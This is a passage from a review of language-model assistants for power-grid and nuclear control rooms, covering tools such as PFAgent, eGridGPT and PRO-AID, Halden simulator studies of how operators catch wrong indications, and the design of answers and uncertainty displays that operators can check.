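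A program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. For example, if the command that removes line 2 causes an error, deleting that command clears the error, but the simulator then models the grid with line 2 still in place. The Greek system's check on arguments is easier to make reliable because it inspects only a few fields, whereas a program can go wrong in far more ways.

PFAgent nevertheless did well in its developers' test of 100 conversations, each with three requests. A general model passed none of them, because its programs did not run. A model with extra training passed 58. Versions that could look up the simulator's manual, worked examples and the exact equipment names passed all 100. However, these versions also used fixed templates, which replace the model's program when the software recognises the request, so the perfect score is partly due to the templates.

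On a harder set of 164 conversations, the best version at first passed only 61 per cent. Nearly all the failures came from outage studies in which the assistant was correct in substance but used a form of command that the grading rules did not accept. The researchers added instructions based on these failures, ran the same conversations again and got 100 per cent. The 61 per cent probably understates the assistant's ability. Measuring how much it improved would require a fresh set of conversations, because the new instructions were written to fix failures in this one.

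### Testing advice by simulation

eGridGPT, whose advice to operators remains untested in real time, uses simulation to check the model's proposals. Choi and colleagues designed it to filter them twice, before and after the operator adds a complication. This can remove an action that would overload another line, provided that the twin matches the present grid.

A filter can only choose among the actions the model suggests, so if the model misses the best one, the operator never sees it. A short list of approved options may also give the impression that nothing else would work. Rojas and colleagues tested their assistant for outage problems, which proposes a correction, has a solver check it and tries again if violations remain. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52 per cent. In the other 22 cases, the solver's check was still useful because it showed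 that the problem remained.

Simulation also covers only what the digital twin represents. If the twin leaves out work permits, a power-flow study can show that closing a breaker relieves an overload, but not that a crew is repairing the line behind that breaker.

### Explaining a diagnosis that another program made

PRO-AID, also from Argonne, is a diagnostic program for nuclear plants and similar installations that relies less on the language model. It uses physical equations, such as the balance of heat entering and leaving a component, to predict how sensor readings should relate to each other. A mismatch too large to be measurement noise counts as a symptom. Each fault produces its own pattern of symptoms, from which the program identifies the fault by logic. The language model is used only afterwards, to explain the finding and answer questions about it.

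In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) tested this on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The facility's staff added 10°C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five symptoms appeared, and their pattern matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the sensor, listed the symptoms and explained why the other faults did not fit.

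The model was less constrained when Dave and colleagues asked it to interpret statistics from individual sensors. For the faulty sensor, it flagged a sudden rise in the average and scatter of the readings as a possible fault. For a healthy one, it described a steady rise in both, added that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time", and classed the sensor as working normally. Both assessments were right, and the distinction between a sudden and a steady rise may be sound. But the model had no fixed threshold for telling them apart, so an operator could not predict which rises it would flag in future.

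A "symbolic engine" sits between the diagnostic program and the model. According to a press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, this engine limits the model's possible output and so "acts to eliminate hallucinations". Dave and colleagues describe it mainly as software that organises the information the model receives. Good information makes fabrication less likely, but the model still generates the text itself. One demonstration involving one fault cannot show how often that text is wrong.

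Argonne National Laboratory has used PRO-AID with data from two US nuclear utilities and in simulator studies with plant operators, though it does not say whether the language model was part of those studies. The laboratory reports that PRO-AID now lists possible faults in order of probability. If the program gives a sensor fault 55 per cent and a failing pump 40 per cent, a fluent explanation of the sensor fault alone would hide a serious alternative. The software should print the ranked list next to the model's explanation.

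### Flexibility and predictability

An assistant that can do more with unexpected questions is harder to predict. Mylonas and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by replacing the model with fixed keyword matching to select a tool, leaving the other software unchanged. The keyword version never broke any of the four rules, but it completed only 77.4 per cent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5 per cent for the version with the model.

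This looks like a clear win for the model until one separates the tasks. Of the 62 ordinary ones, 12 needed two tools in sequence, and the rule-based version could select only one. It failed all of these. Among the other 50, it failed only two, because it confused wind with solar generation. Its success rate on single-step tasks was therefore

48 ÷ 50 = 96 per cent.

In the main test, the version with the model succeeded in 235 of 250 single-step runs (94 per cent). The model's whole advantage came from the two-step tasks, and all 12 used the same pair of tools. A programmer could have added that sequence as one more rule.

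However, the comparison probably overstates how well the fixed rules work. The researchers generated the requests from templates, and only 87 of the 118 texts were distinct. Operators abbreviate, misspell and refer to "that line again", and a fixed vocabulary will miss many such requests. A model can also combine several results in one explanation or, as in the GridMind session, report an imbalance nobody had asked about. A utility can measure how much these differences matter by running both versions on its own 200 test questions, in the operators' original wording.

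Fixed software has practical advantages beyond the success rate. As with rule-based alarm sorting, its errors recur every time, so they are easier to find and correct. A model may choose the right hour in four runs and the wrong one in the fifth. Fixed software is also faster. In a test by Rojas and colleagues on schedules for charging electric vehicles, the assistant took about 30 seconds to reach the result that the solver alone found in less than one. The assistant let users type the request in ordinary language, which is more useful to an occasional user than to an operator who runs the same study every evening.

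A utility can combine methods by sending requests that the software recognises to fixed templates, as PFAgent does, and leaving the rest to the model with a short list of permitted tools. Programmers can use the audit record to find the questions the model receives most often and turn these into templates over time. The question about line 2 is a good candidate because operators need the answer quickly, and a form with fields for the line and the hour would bypass the language model, which could otherwise change 18:00 to 17:00.

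## How operators act on correct and incorrect advice

Some wrong answers still get past software limits, such as a correct calculation for the wrong hour. The operator is then often the last person who can stop the error. Most of the evidence on how well operators stop such errors comes from older kinds of support, mainly computerised procedures and systems that recommend actions without holding a conversation. This evidence is still useful because busy operators using those systems also have to decide whether to check the information they are given.

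### False ticks and false crosses

The most relevant experiment comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway that studies operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. In 2017, Taylor and colleagues reported on a computerised procedure system in the style of the AP1000, a recent reactor design. The system displays the steps of a procedure and uses plant measurements to check whether the plant meets the condition in each step. It shows a green tick if the condition is met and a red cross if it is not. The researchers introduced errors of both kinds, ticks for unmet conditions and crosses for met ones, to see whether participants would notice.

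In *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, Bye (2020) reports that participants noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. The participants were unlicensed operators working at a training centre. Bye gives neither their number nor a detection rate, so the result shows which error is harder to catch but not how often people catch it.

An example suggests why. Suppose a step requires pump A to be running. A false cross stops the procedure for a minute while the operator checks the pump and finds it running. After a false tick, the operator has no reason to stop and goes on to the next step with the pump off, which can leave the plant without cooling that the rest of the procedure depends on. In a grid control room, "Line 1 would be overloaded" corresponds to the cross and "Line 1 stays within its limit" to the tick.

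Operators can miss errors even when they check for them, so carelessness does not fully explain the misses. In *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) report that participants always double-checked the steps, whatever the system showed, but still sometimes overlooked a wrong indication. Errors were hardest to detect when the system wrongly showed what the operators expected to see. Someone who expects a pump to be running may glance at its display and misread it as running.

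Taylor and colleagues also switched off the function that marks the current step. In another test, they switched off the whole system, so participants had to go back to paper. Some struggled to remember which step they had reached. An operator who relies on an assistant to track a long switching sequence could have the same problem if it stops working halfway through.

In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the problem with false ticks did not appear. The crew checked everything, as the plant's rules for conducting operations require and as they had been trained to do. This is the most encouraging result in the field, but the two studies differed in their participants, training and setting as well as in the rule about checking. A utility therefore cannot assume that adding "check every answer" to its own rules would have the same effect.

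Checking everything also takes time, and Bye raises the question of workload directly. He cites a 2014 study by Kim, Jung and Kim in which computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload, especially through confirmation tasks. If operators ask an assistant 50 questions in a 12-hour shift and spend two minutes checking each answer, the checks take

50 × 2 minutes = 100 minutes,

or about 14 per cent of one person's shift. A company that justifies the assistant by the time it saves has to subtract those 100 minutes first.

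Four French reactors of the N4 type, which started up in the late 1990s, have a system that selects the emergency procedure to fit the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2000 review that found the system successful overall but also found signs of over-reliance, with operators accepting its recommendations when in doubt. This is nearly the opposite of the standing instruction to stop and seek advice when unsure. During an incident at the Civaux plant in May 1998, however, operators chose actions that the current procedure did not call for, and working outside the system slowed them down.

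### The adviser who joined the crew

In a nuclear control room, the technical adviser already serves as an independent human check on the crew. Halden researchers tested this role with Swedish operators in 2013. The adviser's presence helped in some circumstances but did not improve crews' overall performance.

Bye attributes this to the adviser becoming a member of the team. The shift supervisor delegated tasks to the adviser, who then no longer provided the independent check the role was meant for. The researchers also observed that advisers had a better overview when they watched the crew on video from a separate room, without taking part. Bye calls the explanation plausible, and in 2020 Halden was still preparing an experiment to test it.

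The finding matters when a second operator checks the assistant's answers. If the second operator has helped word the question or has read the answer on the same screen, both operators are likely to make the same mistake. It is better for the second operator to look up the flow on the ordinary display before hearing what the assistant said. Safety analysts already consider independence in a similar way. According to *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022), whether they may count on a crew to recover from an error depends on work practices, such as using a second checker, and on the technical adviser's independence.

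Teamwork seems to matter most in complicated accidents. In an earlier Halden study, researchers rated how well crews thought and worked together and measured how long they took to diagnose an accident. Crews with better ratings diagnosed a complicated accident faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time), but the ratings had no relation to diagnosis time in a standard accident (0.01). If one operator consults an assistant privately, this could weaken the crew's cooperation even if all the assistant's answers are correct. The Halden studies did not test this because none involved a conversational assistant.

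### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Researchers disagree about whether a system that does more of the work leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Those who think so call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. For example, one assistant might only fetch the flows on two lines, while another also recommends which breaker to open. The second saves more time when it is right. But when it is wrong, the operator may not have looked at the flows and so may have less to judge the recommendation by.

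The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined the results of 18 earlier experiments comparing different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and reported less workload while the system worked, but they lost some situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. The team acknowledges that the studies included few real operators in realistic settings.

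In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the model predicts that it will fall. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed as the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

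Four of the researchers behind the lumberjack model published a reply. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raise five objections:

- The support system never failed. The "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close, and the procedure system went on working correctly.
- The awareness measure asked which plant values were important, not what they were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
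- The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack model, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- Eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection matters most for conversational assistants because a utility wants to know what happens when the assistant gives a wrong answer. In the Halden experiment, the assistant was correct and a valve was faulty, so it would not be surprising if good support helped the crews deal with the valve. The experiment is evidence that licensed crews can use more automation without losing track of the plant, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice bad advice.

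The statistical evidence in the dispute is also weak. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk on four Halden studies, show that the rise in situation awareness only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). The effect on the operators' own ratings, which supports the other side, was clearer.

Jamieson and Skraaning also draw on a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. They searched the records for moments when crews had lost track of events, found 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. They concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another experiment, on a simulator of the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people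 handled failures. According to the talk, that result should be treated with caution because most participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. However, a later slide describes the participants as licensed operators.

Jamieson and Skraaning describe another problem with the lumberjack model. They tried to rank six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using technical criteria such as how long automatic controllers were active, and found that almost any ranking was possible. The same problem would arise with an assistant that finds a document for one question and runs a study for the next.

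The meta-analysis covers failures of the support itself but includes few professionals, while the Halden experiment tested professionals, but their support never failed. Wickens and colleagues say the question is still open for real workplaces. Until it is settled, a cautious utility should assume that its operators will handle wrong recommendations less well than wrong search results.

### Failures in which every part works

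Skraaning has since turned to systemic failures, which neither side of this dispute had tested. In these failures, the automation does what its designers intended but the whole system goes wrong. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes them from elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Its main example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose automatic flight control followed its design but acted on unreliable input, with fatal results. Its nuclear examples include automation that hides a plant fault by compensating for it, and automatic systems that work against each other.

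Many wrong answers from an assistant would come without an error message because no component has failed. For example, if a substation stops sending measurements and the software reuses the last ones it received, the assistant can wrongly report "No overloads found" even though the search, the solver and the language model all worked correctly. Halden has planned experiments on a simulated small reactor, with operators working individually, to find out how such failures affect them and what helps, but Skraaning's talk gives no results.

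People may also react differently to a failure when they regard the system as intelligent. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. Two members were ordinary participants. The third worked for the researchers, pretended to be an artificial teammate, and sometimes failed on purpose, for instance by misunderstanding a request. At other times, part of the display that gave location information failed.

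The two participants worked around the display failure by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed AI failed, teams succeeded only if they kept repeating the request until it complied. Many gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought the mistake must be theirs because they expected the AI to know the task better than they did.

These participants were new to the task. An operator with 20 years' experience would probably be slower to take the blame, though a new trainee might not be. The result also suggests that evidence from older alarm and procedure systems may apply only partly to fluent assistants, since operators may treat them more like the artificial teammate than like the broken display.

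### Automated steps in a nuclear procedure

Some designers would prefer software that proceeds unless the operator objects, rather than software that waits for approval. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared these two arrangements in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*. Students with no experience of the job worked alone on a simulated reactor, following an emergency procedure that the computer partly carried out. The main workload comparison covered 35 of them.

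Overall workload was low, at 22 out of 100 when the software needed the students' approval and 25 when it acted by itself, a difference that could be due to chance. The students felt more hurried when it acted by itself (28 against 19), perhaps because an approval step lets the person set the pace. But they also responded about a fifth faster to a second task in that condition, which suggests they had some attention to spare.

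These measures cover effort, trust and attention. They do not show which arrangement would lead more people to notice a wrong step, although approval steps exist mainly to catch such errors.

Schreck and colleagues also compared their students, who worked alone with automation, with those in an earlier study, who had carried out a similar procedure by hand in crews of three. The students working alone reported a lower workload, 22 against 31, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were not identical. A person working alone also has nobody nearby to notice a false tick, which matters because a manager might see the lower workload as a reason to reduce the crew.

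### Recommendations in a simulated chemical plant

Two papers from a European research project describe in more detail how people work with AI recommendations. Both used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant, where participants had to deal with a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and, in the hardest scenario, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 participants with and without an AI system that detected the fault, selected the procedure and suggested exact control settings. Those with the system reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported less workload. But they were about as successful at recovering the plant as the others, and their situation awareness was lower. The paper's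 abstract mentions increased situation awareness, which does not match this comparison. It may be referring to a result within the AI group, where people who followed the advice more closely had better awareness.

Eye tracking suggests one reason for the lower awareness. When a critical alarm sounded, participants with the AI system looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedure. This is efficient when the suggestion is right, but the procedure is one of the places where they could discover that it is wrong.

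The experiment could not show whether participants would have noticed a bad suggestion, because Abbas and colleagues treated the system's suggestions as the best actions and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. By that measure, a person who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would score worse than one who followed it. The AI group also scored lower on overall performance, but the paper defines this score in two ways, so the result is hard to interpret.

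Abbas and colleagues cite a similar experiment on nuclear procedures, in which 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and decided 25 per cent faster with a support system. These results are good evidence that correct advice helps inexperienced people. Utilities need this evidence too, because an assistant that operators ignore has risks but no benefit.

The second paper, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), is more informative about alarms than about AI. Its 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups with increasing amounts of support. One group saw all alarms alike, and another had the less critical ones filtered out. Filtering made little difference in the two easier scenarios. During the alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms made fewer serious errors and kept the reactor stable for longer,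 but its control settings were less accurate.

The result gives some support for choosing a fixed priority scheme over an assistant that condenses alarms, at least when the scheme is a good one. It needs confirmation, however, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and about one or two would look significant by chance. The difference in serious errors (p = 0.034) could be one of them. In a third group, moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little.

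### Advice from language models

No published experiment appears to have measured how often working grid or nuclear operators catch wrong answers from a language-model assistant. The closest studies test the model rather than the operator. Hwang and colleagues gave a model the reactor operators' exam and suggest that a pass would support its use as a "digital co-pilot". But a model may pass with 20 per cent of its answers wrong, and safety also depends on what the operator does with those answers. Lim and colleagues connected a model to a laboratory installation and conclude that its plain-language answers reduce mental effort. They based this on the answers themselves and did not measure anyone's effort.

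The closest experiment with people took place outside the energy sector. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 participants from Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they searched rooms for victims whose health was getting worse. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model and one without. When the player pressed a key, the model gave directions, such as which victim to reach first, and the screen showed the victims' health for five seconds.

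With the model, participants rescued more victims per step and scored more points, but the total number of victims they saved did not change significantly. They looked less at the game and more at the chat window. Participants in the chemical plant study had similarly looked more at the AI's suggestions.

Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the victims' health rather than from the advice, because participants could see it only when they asked for help. A version that showed health without the model's directions would have separated the two. A similar comparison in a control room would be between an assistant connected to live measurements and an operator with no display, which would make any assistant look better than it is.

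Oveisi and Manjunatha also found that "experts" kept scanning the game while using the model, whereas "novices" turned more towards the chat. They interpret this as a "verification loop", in which experts compare the advice with what they see. This interpretation fits the plant crew at Halden that checked everything, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, a computer program sorted the 13 participants into the two groups by their scores in tests of visual attention, so "expert" here means someone good at tracking moving dots and finding letters on a screen, not a professional. Second, participants may have looked at the game simply to find the next door, so looking there does not mean they were checking the advice.

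The experts may have been ready to catch errors, but the experiment did not test this with deliberately wrong advice. The researchers leave that test to future work. The experts' scores also did not differ significantly from the novices' scores.

A utility therefore has no existing catch rate to use, and asking its operators to estimate one is a poor substitute. Bye and colleagues describe a study in which safety analysts asked instructors and senior reactor operators whether crews could complete certain urgent actions in time. For some actions, only the analysts who walked through the task in detail with these experts discovered that the time was too short. Operators who say they would notice a wrong answer may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

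### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose that operators ask an assistant 50 questions a shift, that 2 per cent of its answers are wrong, and that the operators catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones. All three figures are invented for illustration. In an average shift, the assistant gives

50 × 0.02 = 1 wrong answer,

and the operators miss

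1 × 0.20 = 0.2 of a wrong answer,

or one every five shifts. A control room with two shifts a day has 730 shifts a year, so operators would accept about 146 wrong answers. Most would do little harm. If one in 50 could lead to a severe error, there would still be about three of those a year, before counting the other safeguards that might stop them.

The calculation is optimistic because it applies one catch rate to every error. The Halden participants noticed false crosses and missed false ticks, and wrong indications were hardest to detect when they matched expectations. Suppose instead that operators catch 95 per cent of obvious errors, such as a line that does not exist, but only 35 per cent of plausible ones, such as a flow from the neighbouring hour. If a test contains three obvious errors for each plausible one, the average catch rate is

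0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80 per cent.

The test result looks the same as before, but it holds only for that mixture of errors. The table shows what happens in daily use if the assistant still gives one wrong answer a shift but more of those answers are plausible.

| Plausible share of wrong answers | Errors caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | One every 5 shifts |
| 50% | 65% | About one every 3 shifts |
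| 75% | 50% | One every 2 shifts |
| 100% | 35% | About two every 3 shifts |

The mixture is likely to shift in this direction. Software checks mostly remove the obvious errors, which operators would have caught anyway, and leave the plausible ones. Such checks are still worth having because they reduce the total number of errors. But if they cut the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent and all the remaining errors are plausible, operators miss

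50 × 0.01 × 0.65 ≈ 0.33 of an error per shift,

or about one every three shifts. With an unchanged catch rate of 80 per cent, the utility would have expected one every ten.

Errors also come in groups. For example, an outdated limit in the document store produces the same wrong answer for everyone who asks about that line until somebody notices. When 49 of every 50 answers are correct, operators may gradually check them less carefully. An afternoon-long experiment is too short to show how far their attention would decline.

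A second checker could considerably reduce the number of missed errors, but would have to catch errors that already looked right to one trained person. If a colleague independently caught 80 per cent of the errors the first operator missed, one would get through every 25 shifts instead of every five. If the colleague had read the same answer and caught only 20 per cent of them, one would still get through about every six shifts.

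## Designing answers that operators can check

The way an assistant presents its answers affects how many wrong ones operators catch. The answer "Line 1 stays within its limit" gives an operator no figures to compare with a display. If the assistant also states the hour, flow and limit, the operator can check each one.

Every extra line also takes time to read. Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide some figures for estimating this time in *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives*. They timed 20 professional operators and 20 students on a simplified nuclear simulator. In an emergency procedure, the professionals took an average of 7.2 seconds to perform an action on the controls and 5.3 seconds to select or set a value. The students took 6.1 seconds to make a decision from the procedure. No statistical curve fitted the times for finding and reading information, so a designer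 has to assume a figure, such as five seconds per line.

### Speaking unasked and repeating the question

An assistant can respond only when asked, report a fixed list of events, or let the model decide when to interrupt. Marot and colleagues favour an assistant that sometimes starts the conversation. For example, they suggest it should tell operators at once when a line returns from maintenance, because they can then run a more robust grid. In tense situations, they suggest it should interrupt less often, use fewer words and be easier to dismiss. These are proposals, not results from tests with operators.

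Reading and dismissing a one-line message takes about 12 seconds, so one message a minute during a disturbance would use up a fifth of an operator's time. A fixed list of events that trigger messages is safer than letting the model choose which events to report, because operators know what the list covers. If the model chooses, operators who receive no message cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the model has left something out.

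An assistant can answer a question immediately, ask the operator to confirm its interpretation first, or print its interpretation above the answer. For commands in a control room, *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) recommends confirmation. The assistant states how it has understood the request, highlights the intended action on the screen and waits for the operator to confirm. This resembles three-part communication, and the delay is justified before a switching operation.

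Confirming 50 ordinary questions at 12 seconds each would take ten minutes of a shift. If the assistant instead prints "Line 2 out, today 18:00" above the answer, the operator can read it in five seconds and correct the hour if it is wrong.

Sometimes a question omits a condition that determines the answer. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory asked an assistant for the stiffness of the alloy Inconel 690. It gave values between 207 and 211 gigapascals, which are right at room temperature. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F. When the researchers asked which factor mattered most, the assistant named temperature.

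The limit of a power line can depend on the weather, so "What is the limit of line 1?" may have several correct answers. Ordinary software can store a list of required conditions for each type of question and prompt the operator for any that are missing. Selecting a condition takes the operator about five seconds.

### What the operator sees first

A chat answer usually begins with a sentence stating a conclusion, whereas a dashboard begins with figures. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats with 57 people who had experience with AI. Each person judged 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, which a detection program had already classified, six of them wrongly. One group saw only the program's classifications, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could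 ask a chatbot about the same explanations.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have judged 14 of the 20 alerts correctly, or 70 per cent. The chat group did barely better, although it rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated its own. The significance tests cover all three groups together, so they do not establish a difference between chat and dashboard, and the participants were not control-room operators. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing a format because people like it.

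*Explainability Assistant* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison for models of energy consumption. Three experts answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with a dashboard and 100 per cent with a chat assistant. Each expert answered five questions per format, so the difference is one answer out of 15.

These results suggest that a control-room assistant should give the measured or calculated value and its limit before any explanation. Neither study tested this order, but it adds no reading time and lets operators form their own view before they read the assistant's explanation.

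### Sources, data age and gaps

An assistant can cite its source by naming a document, linking to the exact step, or showing the step next to the answer. A document name alone is weak evidence. When the Idaho researchers asked for five publications on microreactors, the assistant attributed one book to the wrong person and listed another that does not appear to exist. Software should build the reference from the retrieved passage instead of letting the model write it.

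If the answer gives only a document's name, the operator has to open the document, select the section and read the step, which takes about 18 seconds. A direct link reduces this to 12 seconds, and showing the step in the answer reduces it to 5. The displayed text should include the step number, the revision and any caution that precedes the step, even if this adds a few seconds.

Calculations need a different kind of reference. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that operators need to understand the assumptions behind a recommendation and how it was computed. *B2G-Agent* (2026), a tool for coordinating buildings with the electricity network, has a panel with five views of the computation, including the structured request, the tool calls and the simulation results. That is useful for an engineer investigating an error, but too much for an operator with only a few minutes. The answer should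 show the assumptions that could reverse it if wrong, such as "line 3 in service", and link to the rest.

The age of the data is one of these assumptions. A study's finish time can be misleading, because a solver may finish at 18:00 using a flow measured at 17:48. Displaying "Oldest input: 12 minutes" is more informative, and the operator doesn't have to calculate the age.

Marot and colleagues want the assistant to state the probable cause of any uncertainty, such as missing data or a poor forecast. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cites research that found people benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain. If the assistant reports "No data from Northfield since 17:48" instead of "Confidence: medium", the operator knows which substation to call.

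Answers should also show conflicting data. Dreslin and Baweja cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while its transponder indicated a commercial flight. A single confidence figure would hide such a conflict. In a grid control room, if the breaker status is "open" but the meter shows 200 MW, the answer should show both readings.

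### Declining and asking for approval

An assistant that lacks a reliable answer can reply "I don't know", offer a guess with a warning, or explain what failed and where to look instead. The guess is the most dangerous option because an operator in a hurry may remember the number and forget the warning. An explanation such as "No result: the solver failed for the outage of line 2. Open the contingency display" takes about five seconds to read and seven to act on.

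Research suggests that an assistant's early errors are a bigger problem for operators' trust than frequent refusals to answer. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* reports a test in which 68 people saw a model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Trust fell immediately. It recovered equally well whether people then received confidence scores, an explanation of the system's abilities or a chance to give feedback. Everyone received one of these remedies, so the test does not show whether any of them is better than nothing. Some participants still distrusted the model after it had answered many later questions correctly.

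For approvals, the simplest design is a yes-or-no button, which takes about seven seconds. A preview that highlights the breaker on the network diagram adds about five seconds. A stricter design makes the operator find the breaker on the ordinary diagram and enter its number, which takes about 18 seconds. The number must come from the diagram because copying it from the assistant's prompt would repeat any error. The utility can reserve this stricter design for switching. *B2G-Agent* also offers "correct" alongside "confirm" and "reject", which is useful when only the hour is wrong.

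### Estimating how uncertain an answer is

Asking the model how sure it is takes little effort, but its reply is weak evidence of how reliable the answer is. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that a model may give different answers to the same question without hedging any of them, or hedge in a way that does not reflect how much its answers vary. Software can estimate uncertainty in three better ways, though each fails in some cases.

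*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. The Idaho researchers asked three questions in three wordings each and measured cosine similarity. This method turns two texts into lists of word counts, A and B, and calculates

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|).

The software calculates A · B by multiplying the two counts for each word and adding up the products. |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A, and |B| is the same for B. Two texts score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

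Consider "Losing line 2 would overload line 1" and "Losing line 2 would not overload line 1". Counting every word and number, the similarity is

9 ÷ (√9 × √10) ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent,

although the sentences have opposite meanings. The Idaho paper gives a similar warning. Its figures for Inconel show the reverse problem too. Two short answers with different values, 211 and 208 gigapascals, scored 95 per cent, while a longer answer with 207 scored only about 64 per cent against them. For an operator's question, the software should instead compare the verdicts and values, and report, for example, that four of five runs found an overload.

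Agreement does not prove that an answer is right. If the document store holds an outdated limit, all five runs may repeat it. Each run should also have its own conversation. The Idaho researchers used a single conversation and acknowledge that earlier answers may have influenced later ones. At two seconds per run, five runs in a row take ten seconds. Running them at the same time avoids most of the delay but needs more computing power.

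*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, which falls as the text gets longer. Ten tokens at 95 per cent each give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent, and 20 give 36 per cent, even if the extra tokens only add a correct unit and source. Taking an average removes this effect, but the result still measures how likely the wording is, not whether line 1 is overloaded. Training a model to follow instructions can also push its probabilities towards 0 or 100 per cent. The method takes almost no extra time, but some suppliers do not disclose the probabilities.

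An *agreement with sources* score measures how closely each phrase in an answer matches the retrieved passages. VIPER, a maintenance tool for nuclear plants that Idaho National Laboratory (2024) developed with input from a utility, shades the text of its chat answers according to such a score. The score can expose an invented clause, but a phrase copied from an outdated procedure will still match its source perfectly. The score also misses omissions. If an answer leaves out "transformer 2 must be in service", every remaining phrase can still score well.

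### Showing the uncertainty

People need some indication of uncertainty because they tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models, according to a study described by UC Irvine (2025). In the study, 301 people worked with sets of 40 general questions, and adding phrases that expressed uncertainty helped them judge the answers more accurately. Eikema and colleagues' work implies that such phrases should be based on a measured estimate of uncertainty rather than the model's own choice of words.

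Designers can also colour an answer to show how well it agrees with its source. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 people several ways of marking this agreement. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green over designs that marked only doubtful passages or added numerical scores. They also found the fully coloured answers easier to validate than plain text.

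These ratings do not show that people found more errors. The researchers wrote the answers and set the scores by hand, so participants never saw a wrong phrase in green. In the first experiment, about half the answer was wrong, yet displaying the scores raised people's trust in the AI. They may have valued its openness, but an operator who trusts an assistant more because it marks its errors may check the unmarked text less. The colours are also a problem because colour-blind operators may confuse red and green, and control rooms already use colours to show the state of equipment.

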